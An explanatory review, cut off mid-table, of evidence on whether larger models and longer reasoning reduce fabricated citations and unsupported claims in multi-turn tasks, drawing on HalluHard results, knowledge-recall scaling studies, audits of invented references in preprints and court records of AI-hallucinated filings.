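# Whether longer reasoning and larger models reduce fabrication in multi-turn, citation-heavy tasks

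## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a model's factual statement a hallucination, or fabrication, when neither its cited source nor any other evidence supports it. People who need reliable answers often ask for citations so that errors are easier to catch, but models sometimes invent the sources or attribute invented content to real ones. Developers can try to improve a model by making it larger or by having it reason longer before it answers. The evidence conflicts on whether either change reduces fabrication in conversations with several exchanges and many citations.

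### An example in three turns

Suppose a student writing about how researchers test chatbots for accuracy asks a model for the main tests, with sources. The model lists several, including SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and cites the paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei and colleagues (2024). The paper exists and the citation details are right. Next, the student asks which test would suit a study of how models handle recent news. The model recommends SimpleQA, saying its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", and cites the same paper. Finally, the student asks for a literature review paragraph, and the model writes one that repeats the claim about time-sensitive questions with the same citation.

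Wei and colleagues, by contrast, had required questions whose answers do not change over time. The conversation is an illustration, but the faulty statement is real. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives it as an example of what a model produced when asked for cited answers.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so this conversation has three turns. A claim is one checkable statement, with its citation, extracted from a longer answer; a single paragraph may contain a dozen. The claim about SimpleQA is a content failure, meaning the source exists but does not support the statement. It would be a reference failure if the model had cited a paper that does not exist, or given the wrong year or authors for a real one. A reader can catch an invented title in seconds with a search engine, but the student who looks up Wei and colleagues will find the paper where the citation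 places it and will have to read it to discover the problem.

Before each reply, a model reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. By the third turn of the example, those answers include the mistaken sentence about SimpleQA. Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the conversation.

### Size, memory and search

A model's size is its number of parameters. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines these as the learnable weights that training adjusts to improve the model's performance. Each parameter is a number, and no single one holds a fact. According to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page, a model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion of these numbers, which together encode what it has learned about language and the world.

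Most makers of commercial models keep parameter counts secret, so much of the evidence on size comes from comparing tiers. A tier is a model's place in its maker's range, such as Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of price. A higher-tier model probably has more parameters, but its maker may also have trained it differently. A gap in results between tiers is therefore weaker evidence about size than a gap between models whose parameter counts are public.

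A model that answers from memory relies only on its parameters, which contain no list of papers to consult. It writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely continuation. For a famous paper, that continuation is usually correct because the title, authors and year appeared together many times in the training data. For an obscure paper, the model may combine a surname common in the field with a plausible year and a suitable journal, and the resulting reference may not match any published paper. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes hallucination partly to training that favors plausible text over accurate text. The problem is worst for niche facts, which appear so rarely in the training data that the model learns them only partially.

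*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten commercial models and found that keeping only citations on which three or more models agreed raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This is probably because many models have stored the same well-known papers, while the citations they invent differ from model to model.

With web search, the system queries a search engine and adds the results to the text that the model reads before it answers. The model can then copy a title and author list from a real record, but it may have seen only an abstract or a search snippet, and it can misdescribe even a source that it has in full. Legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites.

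### Reasoning, and what one might expect from it

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Given the student's second question, such a model might write down what it recalls about each test and compare that with what a study of recent news requires before replying. Many of these models have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as none, low, medium, high and max, which controls how much of this reasoning the model does. Higher effort generally takes more time and costs more money. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model has the same stored knowledge at high effort as at low effort, but it can do more reasoning with that knowledge.

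Larger models might fabricate less because more parameters can store more facts, including rarely mentioned ones, and a model that has reliably stored a paper's details should be less likely to invent them. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* summarizes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, which found that 55% of the citations GPT-3.5 generated were entirely fabricated, compared with 18% for its successor, GPT-4. But OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count, and the two models also differed in their training, so the drop can't be attributed to size alone. However large the model, some facts will be too rare in its training data to be stored reliably, and a model that partly remembers more material may attempt more detailed statements.

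Reasoning might help in a different way, by giving the model a chance to check its draft. While working through the student's question, the model might recall that SimpleQA's answers must stay fixed, notice that its draft conflicts with this, and drop the claim. It might also find that it recalls too little and abstain, which means declining to answer or stating that it does not know or cannot verify something.

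Longer reasoning is not guaranteed to reduce fabrication, because a model that reasons without looking anything up gains no new evidence. If the model learned vague or mistaken information about the SimpleQA paper in training, longer reasoning draws on that same information and may produce a more elaborate defense of the same error. If the model can search, reasoning can also lead it to open the paper. It is therefore hard to attribute an improvement to reasoning alone in any test where the model also had web access.

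### How researchers count failures

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail on reference or content. If a checker examines 20 claims from a conversation and finds two with nonexistent sources and five whose real sources do not support them, the rate is 35%. For computer code, where citations are rare, the rate is the share of answers with at least one invented element, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Checking by hand is slow, so most large tests rely on a judge, a system built on a language model that decides whether a claim is supported.

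Tests made of short questions often report a different measure, the guess rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either answers wrongly or declines. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10 has a guess rate of 75% (30 of 40). A second model that gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45 has a guess rate of only 25% (15 of 60), although it answers fewer questions correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the guess rate as the "hallucination rate", so two figures with that label can measure quite different behavior.

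### Invented references in scientific papers

The scientific literature now contains many fabricated citations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from three preprint repositories and one archive of journal articles. Preprints are papers that authors post before or without journal review.

The researchers looked for references whose titles do not exist. Software extracted each title and searched for it in an index built from the academic databases Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic references. That left 2.33% without a match, and a second attempt to extract the titles correctly reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers searched for the rest in Google Scholar and called any they still could not verify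 "unmatched".

Some unmatched references are real, because some works are missing from every index and software misreads some titles. Zhao and colleagues found that the unmatched share stayed fairly level in the years before chatbots, through late 2022, so they treated that level as their method's ordinary error and counted only the excess. If 1.0% of references had failed to match before and 1.4% failed later, for instance, they would attribute 0.4 percentage points to language models. Their estimates for August 2025, the last month they measured, differ widely between collections.

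| Collection | Papers examined | References examined | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

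Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. They reasonably regard this as a lower bound, because the matching was lenient about spelling and formatting, and the Google Scholar step accepted a title if several papers had already cited it. An invented reference that authors copied from one another could therefore pass as real. More importantly, the audit cannot detect content failures, in which a real paper is cited for a claim it does not make. Zhao and colleagues consider these more common than invented citations and harder to detect.

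Most of the growth in invented references came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched, which is consistent with authors accepting a model's suggestions and checking only some of them. Review did little to remove these references. In a set of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references that the researchers attributed to models remained in the published versions.

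The audit cannot show which models invented the references, because finished papers carry no reliable record of the model an author used, its size or its effort setting. Even the link to language models is statistical. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have higher rates of invented references (a correlation of 0.44), but the method estimates an excess across a whole collection and does not classify individual references. Zhao and colleagues remark that the numbers kept rising while reasoning models and search tools improved. The total also depends on how many authors use models and how carefully they check the output, so a rapid spread in use could hide a fall in each model's error rate.

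Comparing models requires giving each the same requests. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* did this with ten models, which produced 69,557 citations, and found that improvement differed by provider. The 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for sources contained no formal citations, so every invented reference followed an explicit request to cite. Answers without citations can also be false, but they give the reader less to check.

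### Fabricated citations in court

Court decisions provide a different kind of record, because judges describe the fabrications they find. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Its labels resemble the distinction between reference and content failures. "Fabricated" marks authorities that do not exist, while "False Quotes" and "Misrepresented" mark real ones that someone misquoted or misdescribed.

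The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The pace seems to be slowing, with 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. That may well be right, but more careful checking by lawyers would also lower the count, and the database seldom records which model a litigant used.

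### The competing views

There are five main views about what affects fabrication. One is that larger models fabricate less. A second is that reasoning reduces fabrication, and a third is that reasoning increases it. A fourth gives more weight to training incentives, especially whether training rewards guessing, and a fifth gives more weight to access to sources. Much also depends on two disputed points: whether errors carry over from one turn to the next, and whether results on short questions predict results in long conversations with citations.

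## The view that larger models fabricate less

The best evidence that larger models fabricate less comes from HalluHard, the benchmark on which a model made the false statement about SimpleQA. Fan and colleagues built it from 950 opening questions in law, academic research, medicine and programming. The tested model answers an opening question, then a second language model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions. Each request includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. An automated judge then searches the web and checks the claims, reading the cited sources in full where it can.

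With web search switched off, the average hallucination rate fell with each step up in model tier. OpenAI's rates fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The drop was larger for Anthropic's models, from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. The higher-tier of Google's two Gemini 3 models also had the lower rate. The table lists these rates and includes GPT-5.2, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5, for comparison.

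| Model, without search | Average | Law | Coding | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 50.3 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 36.8 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 62.5 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
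| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 25.7 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.5 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 31.7 | 85.9 | 84.1 |

### Large gains in law and code, small ones in research and medicine

The averages combine very different results across subjects. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate fell by 24.5 percentage points in law and 20.7 in coding, but by only 5.8 in research and 2.5 in medicine. From Haiku to Opus, it fell by 22.3 points in law and 36.8 in coding, but by 8.9 in research and 10.1 in medicine. Fan and colleagues checked at most 1,500 claims per model in each of the three cited subjects, and up to five of those came from the same answer, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 are effectively tied in medicine.

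The average also mixes units, because the coding figure counts answers and the others count claims. Leaving coding out gives a better idea of citation-heavy work. On the three remaining subjects, the mean rate falls from 89.8% to 78.9% between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, and from 85.2% to 71.5% between Haiku and Opus. Those are real improvements, but most of the checked claims from GPT-5 and Opus still fail.

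Results on research questions probably improve so little because of the kind of knowledge the questions require. Even strong models fail on content much more often than on references. On these questions, Opus 4.5 without search had a reference failure rate of 38.6% and a content failure rate of 83.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the gap reflects how often each kind of information appears online. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but the details of its method may appear only in the paper itself. That would also explain why the rates stayed so high even though half of the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations.

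Law may have improved more because textbooks, judgments and exam guides often restate the same doctrines. Many HalluHard law questions concern such doctrines, including one on whether a court should admit a witness's account of what a defendant said the night before an alleged crime. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it directly, since law and medicine differ in many other ways.

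The coding results allow a closer comparison because the tasks are similar across programming languages. Python is far more widely used than Scala or Elixir, so models see more of it in training. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the share of Python answers with an invented element fell by about half, from 56.7% to 28.7%. It fell less steeply in Scala (80.0% to 63.3%) and Elixir (84.7% to 62.0%). In the Claude family, however, the rate fell about as steeply in Elixir (67.3% to 23.3%) as in Python (52.0% to 20.0%). Rare subjects are therefore harder for models, but models can still improve on them.

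Strict scoring also makes progress on rare details hard to see. The judge fails a claim if any part of it lacks support, so a claim with four details passes only if all four are right. Suppose a small model gets each detail right 40% of the time and a larger one 55% of the time, with independent errors. The share of failed claims then falls only from 97% to 91%. If the same 15-point improvement starts from 70%, failures fall from 76% to 48%. These invented figures come close to the actual GPT-5 results in research and law. A larger model may thus have learned considerably more about research papers than the change in its hallucination rate suggests, although about nine in ten of its claims about them still fail.

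### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on controlled sets of facts, such as that the capital of the USA is Washington, D.C., stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

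Suppose an accurate record of one research paper, with its authors, year and main findings, takes 1,000 bits. The 7-billion-parameter model could hold records of 14 million papers if it stored nothing else, and a 70-billion-parameter model could hold 140 million. Real models also have to store grammar, computer code and everything else they learn, so the true numbers would be much lower, but a bigger model should still be able to cite more of the literature from memory.

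A model's size limits how many facts it can memorize, and it reaches that limit only after training on the same facts many times. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the number of facts a model can memorize grows linearly with its size. For a model of fixed size, the number rises quickly at first with repeated training on the same facts, then levels off after about 1,000 passes through the data. The linear fit, based on models of up to 38 million parameters, correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger, but today's commercial models are thousands of times larger than that.

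In ordinary training, how often a model sees a fact depends mostly on how many documents mention it. The holding of a famous court case may appear in thousands of documents, while the dosage table in a little-read guideline may appear in only one. A larger model has room for the table but may not see it often enough to learn it. Capacity can also run short. Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, holds only a fraction of all public facts, yet the fact-memorization study estimated that storing every fact in it would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data, according to a summary in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026).

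### Which facts extra parameters add

Li tested whether these patterns hold in full-sized models. The test began with 1,400 short factual questions at seven levels of obscurity, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguous names. Some ask for the founding year of a museum or university. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author. This is similar to recalling a citation, because a model cannot work out the answer by reasoning and can easily make up a plausible one.

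The strength of the study is that it includes 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose makers publish the parameters, so their sizes are known. They range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and come from 19 makers. Li fitted a line of the form

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + b

where A is the share of questions a model answers correctly, averaged over the seven levels, N is the number of parameters in billions, and b is a constant. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and each doubling adds about 5. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between models.

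Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds about as much to the score as going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second step requires ten times as many new parameters. Li attributes this to how unevenly people write about the world. A few subjects appear very often and a very large number hardly appear at all, so each further set of facts a model could learn is rarer than the last.

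The gain also depends heavily on how obscure the questions are:

| Obscurity of the questions | Gain from a tenfold increase in size (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Level 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| Level 2 | 14.4 |
| Level 3 | 27.5 |
| Level 4 | 29.7 |
| Level 5 | 22.4 |
| Level 6 | 7.7 |
| Level 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Small models already answer most of the easiest questions, and even very large ones miss most of the hardest, so extra parameters help most with questions of medium difficulty. This may explain the HalluHard results. If much of the legal and coding knowledge that models need is of medium difficulty, while the details of papers and medical guidelines are more obscure, moving up a model tier would help with law and code but do little for papers and guidelines. Li's results on little-known researchers are consistent with this. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could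 not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose work had 10 to 50 citations.

Part of this pattern comes from how Li sorted the questions. Li used six models of increasing size as markers and set each question's level by the smallest one that answered it correctly. Li also dropped the questions that a smaller marker model got right and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total, judging that their answers were probably ambiguous. This procedure favors questions on which size helps, so it probably makes the fit look somewhat tighter than it would on an unfiltered set, but it can't easily account for a trend across 93 models from 19 makers. Li also cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues that found the same logarithmic relationship for rare facts within BLOOM, a single family of models.

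Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each word they process, so their size can mean either the total number of parameters or the number in use. Li found that the total predicts recall better. A model can therefore be cheap to run and still store many facts, which is another reason to treat price as only a rough guide to size.

Li's scores measure recall, not fabrication. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn zero, so a model that scores 60% might have invented answers to the other 40% of questions or declined to answer them. Better recall reduces fabrication only where the model would otherwise have guessed. Whether a model guesses or declines when it can't recall the answer depends largely on what its training rewarded.

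### Partial knowledge

A model with some knowledge of a subject may be more likely to invent details than a model with none. Li tests models with the same question about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. The two models come from different companies and dates, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it illustrates an intermediate stage of learning, in which GPT-4o knew enough to recognize the contest but not enough to name its challenges.

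Fan and colleagues studied this stage with 350 short questions. Some concerned real but little-known items, such as artworks shown in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that did not exist. The models abstained more often when the item was fictitious and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that a model's training data contains nothing about a fictitious title but often a little about an obscure real one, which gives a guess some chance of being right.

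If that is correct, adding parameters has two opposing effects. It reduces fabrication by turning some facts that a small model half remembers into firm knowledge, but it also creates new occasions to guess, because the large model faintly remembers some facts that the small model didn't retain at all. The HalluHard averages suggest that the first effect is usually larger, at least among models from the same maker. It may not be larger for every subject, and the near-tie between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 in medicine is what one would expect if the two effects roughly cancelled out.

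### Other differences between tiers

Differences in training may explain part of the gap between tiers. A company may give its most expensive model better data and more training in answering carefully, or it may train the small model partly on the large model's output. Fan and colleagues describe Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as having progressively stronger reasoning, so the comparison may reflect reasoning ability as well as stored knowledge.

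Li's test gives some evidence that the Claude tiers differ greatly in how much knowledge they store. Haiku 4.5 answered 47.1% of the questions correctly and Opus 4.5 answered 71.1%. On Li's line relating accuracy to model size, that 24-point gap corresponds to a roughly thirtyfold difference. This figure is very rough, because size estimates made this way can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and a model that often declines to answer appears smaller than it is.

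Reasoning effort also varied in the OpenAI comparison. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini ran at the "minimal" setting and GPT-5 ran with reasoning off, so the smaller models could reason a little more. The test therefore slightly understates GPT-5's advantage if reasoning reduces fabrication, and overstates it if reasoning increases fabrication. The Claude comparison is cleaner because all the models ran at high effort, although the same setting may not produce the same amount of reasoning in each model.

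A more serious difficulty is that a new generation can improve results as much as a higher tier does. Fan and colleagues tested both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and the average rate fell from 71.8% to 58.8%. That 13.0-point drop is about three times the drop from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 (4.1 points) and nearly as large as the drop from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 (13.3 points). In the Claude family, the rate fell 13.9 points from Haiku to Sonnet and 5.6 points from Sonnet to Opus.

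The new generation also brought the largest improvements in the areas where higher tiers had helped least. In medicine, the rate fell by 20.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, compared with 2.5 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. In research, it fell by 11.7 points, about twice the drop across all three GPT-5 tiers. More recent training data can't easily explain this, because Fan and colleagues chose guidelines available before 2023 and papers published no later than 2023, and both models' training data extend well beyond that year.

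GPT-5.2 also doesn't seem to recall more facts than GPT-5. On Li's questions, GPT-5 scored 75.8% without reasoning, while the releases from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72%. Some of that drop may come from newer models declining to answer more often. But GPT-5.2 answered fewer of the short questions correctly and still had fewer failed claims in HalluHard, so the improvement did not require recalling more facts. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed how the model behaves when it is unsure, for example by training it to make more cautious statements or to prefer sources it has learned well.

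This conclusion fits a broader result in Li's study. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled barely more than older ones of the same size, with an estimated gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, models of a given size became much better at reasoning. If training improvements add few facts per parameter, a large drop in fabrication at a similar size must come mainly from better use of the facts a model already has.

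Comparisons across companies further weaken the case that larger models fabricate less. Moonshot's Kimi-K2-thinking had an average hallucination rate of 80.1%, slightly worse than Haiku 4.5's. Li lists the next model in that line, Kimi K2.5, at a trillion parameters, while Haiku 4.5's score on Li's questions suggests it is many times smaller. A very large model can thus fabricate as much as another company's small one. Size is still a fairly good guide to fabrication within a single company's range, where training methods are more alike.

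### Questions a model should decline

HalluHard mostly tests what a model says when it answers. The software that extracts claims skips statements of uncertainty, and the judge does not count an abstention as a hallucination. In practice, people also ask questions that have no good answer. A lawyer may request a precedent for an argument that no court has accepted, or a student may ask for the findings of a paper that a classmate misremembered. The right response is to decline or to say that the source does not seem to exist.

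HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, included both tasks that called for an answer and tasks that the model should refuse. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones when an answer was called for, but not necessarily when they should have refused. This is consistent with the research on storage. A model with more parameters has more facts to use in an answer, but that doesn't by itself make it refuse when it lacks the one it needs.

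The finding matters for work with citations because a request for a source pushes the model to supply one. A larger model is more likely to name a suitable source correctly if one exists and many documents discuss it, but size may do little to prevent fabrication when no such source exists.

### Recall in newer models

The HalluHard paper covers Claude models only up to Opus 4.5. For later models, Li's results roughly indicate how much each one recalls, but not how often it fabricates. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 68.2% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 69.8% with reasoning on, so the two tiers scored almost the same. Claude Fable 5 reached 80.5%.

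On Li's line, these scores correspond to estimated sizes of about 584 billion parameters for Sonnet 5, 738 billion for Opus 4.7 and 3.5 trillion for Fable 5, although the ranges around these estimates overlap. If stored knowledge largely determines how much a model fabricates, Fable 5 should fabricate less than the other two, and Sonnet 5 about as much as Opus 4.7.

Refusals complicate even this comparison, because the later Opus models decline more of Li's questions than earlier ones. This lowers their scores and makes them look smaller than they are. Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, well below Opus 4.5, and Li attributes the drop mainly to caution rather than lost knowledge.

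Larger models may continue to improve on obscure facts for some time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Li considers larger than GPT-5, answered 67.4% of the level 6 questions, compared with 43.9% for GPT-5. On the most obscure level, the best models answered about 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

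## The view that reasoning reduces fabrication

Training fixes what a model has stored, but users and developers can still choose how much it reasons before answering. Turning reasoning on might reduce fabrication even if longer reasoning doesn't reduce it further, so the two effects need separate tests. HalluHard offers some evidence on both. Turning reasoning on lowered the average hallucination rate of two OpenAI models by 5 to 7 percentage points but barely changed the rate of a DeepSeek model. Raising reasoning effort beyond a low setting brought smaller and less consistent reductions.

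### Switching reasoning on

Fan and colleagues ran three models with reasoning off and on, all without web search. Comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing model tiers isolates the effect of size, because a model should have the same stored knowledge in both modes. The OpenAI models reasoned at medium effort, their default. DeepSeek sells the two modes of V3.2 under separate names, Chat and Reasoner.

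| Model | Reasoning | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | off | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5 | on | 64.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 58.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 75.8 | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | on | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

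With reasoning on, GPT-5 improved in every subject, including by about 9 points in both medicine and coding. GPT-5.2 improved most in law, by 12.9 points. Both models improved less on research questions, where the rate fell by only about 4 points and at least three quarters of the checked claims still failed. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 also helped more than turning on reasoning in GPT-5, since GPT-5.2 had a lower average rate with reasoning off (58.8%) than GPT-5 had with it on (64.8%).

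In medicine, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly with reasoning, from 72.7% to 74.0%. A difference that small could easily be chance, so it is better read as no improvement than as harm. The lack of improvement is still surprising, given how much reasoning helped GPT-5 in the same subject. GPT-5.2's rate without reasoning was already much lower than GPT-5's, so OpenAI may have trained it to handle medical questions the way GPT-5 does with reasoning, but the benchmark can't confirm this.

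Python is an exception. With reasoning on, the share of Python answers containing an invented element rose from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5 and from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2. These percentages correspond to 150 Python answers per run, so either rise alone could be chance. But DeepSeek's Python rate also rose, from 48.7% to 59.7%, and rises in all three comparisons are harder to dismiss as chance. In Scala, Elixir and R, reasoning lowered the share for both GPT models, and GPT-5's rate in Scala fell from 63.3% to 41.3%.

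The scoring rule may explain part of it. An answer fails if it contains even one invented function, so longer programs have more chances to fail. If each function call has a 1% chance of being invented, a program with 30 calls fails 26% of the time and one with 40 calls fails 33% of the time. If reasoning leads a model to write longer programs, each call has to be more reliable to keep the failure rate from rising. Models already perform well in Python, which leaves less room for that improvement than in Scala or Elixir. Fan and colleagues don't report program lengths, so this explanation is a guess.

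DeepSeek's higher average with reasoning comes entirely from coding. On the three subjects with citations, its mean rate fell from 78.5% to 77.5%, which Fan and colleagues reasonably treat as no meaningful difference. The same mean fell from 78.9% to 72.7% for GPT-5 and from 66.2% to 60.9% for GPT-5.2.

Counts of wrong references show a similar split between the companies. With reasoning on, the number of incorrect references in first answers to research questions fell from 299 to 223 for GPT-5 and from 166 to 152 for GPT-5.2, but rose from 331 to 433 for DeepSeek. These are totals, so a model that cites more sources can give more wrong references without becoming less accurate. Even so, a reader checking every reference would have had more wrong ones to deal with when DeepSeek's reasoning was on.

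### Evidence from ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares two reasoning models (o3 and gpt-5-thinking) with two faster ones (GPT-4o and gpt-5-main), based on what people ask ChatGPT.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
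| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Within the GPT-5 generation, the reasoning model's share of incorrect claims was less than half the non-reasoning model's, and it also made more correct claims. These error rates are far below HalluHard's because the models could browse, everyday questions are easier, and the traffic was not made up of requests for detailed citations.

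The older pair shows no such benefit. o3, which reasons, had almost the same share of incorrect claims as GPT-4o and slightly more answers with a major error. Reasoning itself can't explain the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, since both models reason. Something in how OpenAI trained the newer model must have made the difference.

The gap between the newer pair may also partly reflect differences in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* presents gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, so they may be two separately trained models rather than one model in two modes.

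The University of Hong Kong reached a similar conclusion after ranking 37 models. Reasoning models such as Qwen 3 (Thinking) and Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) avoided hallucination better than general-purpose ones. Comparing different models has the same weakness to a greater degree, because companies tend to build reasoning into their newest and most capable products, which may hallucinate less for other reasons.

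### More effort

Fan and colleagues tested effort levels only on the legal questions. The table lists their failure rates, the number of claims they checked and the number of distinct references. The number of failed claims is the failure rate multiplied by the number of claims checked.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Claims checked | Failed claims | Distinct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
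| GPT-5.2 | none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 588 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 417 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 493 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 380 | 920 |
| Opus 4.5 | low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 547 | 734 |
| Opus 4.5 | medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 621 | 895 |
| Opus 4.5 | high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 651 | 1,073 |

For GPT-5.2, most of the benefit came from going from no reasoning to low effort, which cut the fabrication rate by 17.6 points. The rate then rose by 4.7 points at medium effort and fell by 7.8 at high. Opus 4.5's rate varied by no more than 1.5 points across the effort levels tested. Fan and colleagues did not test Opus without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps it at all.

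The rise from low to medium would be odd if it were real, because it would mean that a moderate amount of extra reasoning makes legal citations worse and a larger amount makes them better. It may only reflect which claims the researchers happened to sample. If every claim were an independent draw, the standard error of the difference between two rates would be

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of claims. With 28.8% of 1,449 and 33.5% of 1,472, this gives 1.7 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, from 1.3 to 8.1 points. It excludes zero, so on this calculation the rise looks real.

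However, the claims were not independent, because they came from only 100 conversations, with three answers in each and up to five checked claims per answer. Claims in one conversation share a subject, and several may rest on the same error about a case. A model that gets one wrong is therefore more likely to get the others wrong, so 15 claims from one conversation provide less information than 15 claims from 15 conversations. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per conversation (about 14.6 in this study) and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. Fan and colleagues do not publish ρ, but the effect of different values is easy to calculate.

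| Correlation within a conversation (ρ) | Standard error (points) | 95% range for the rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
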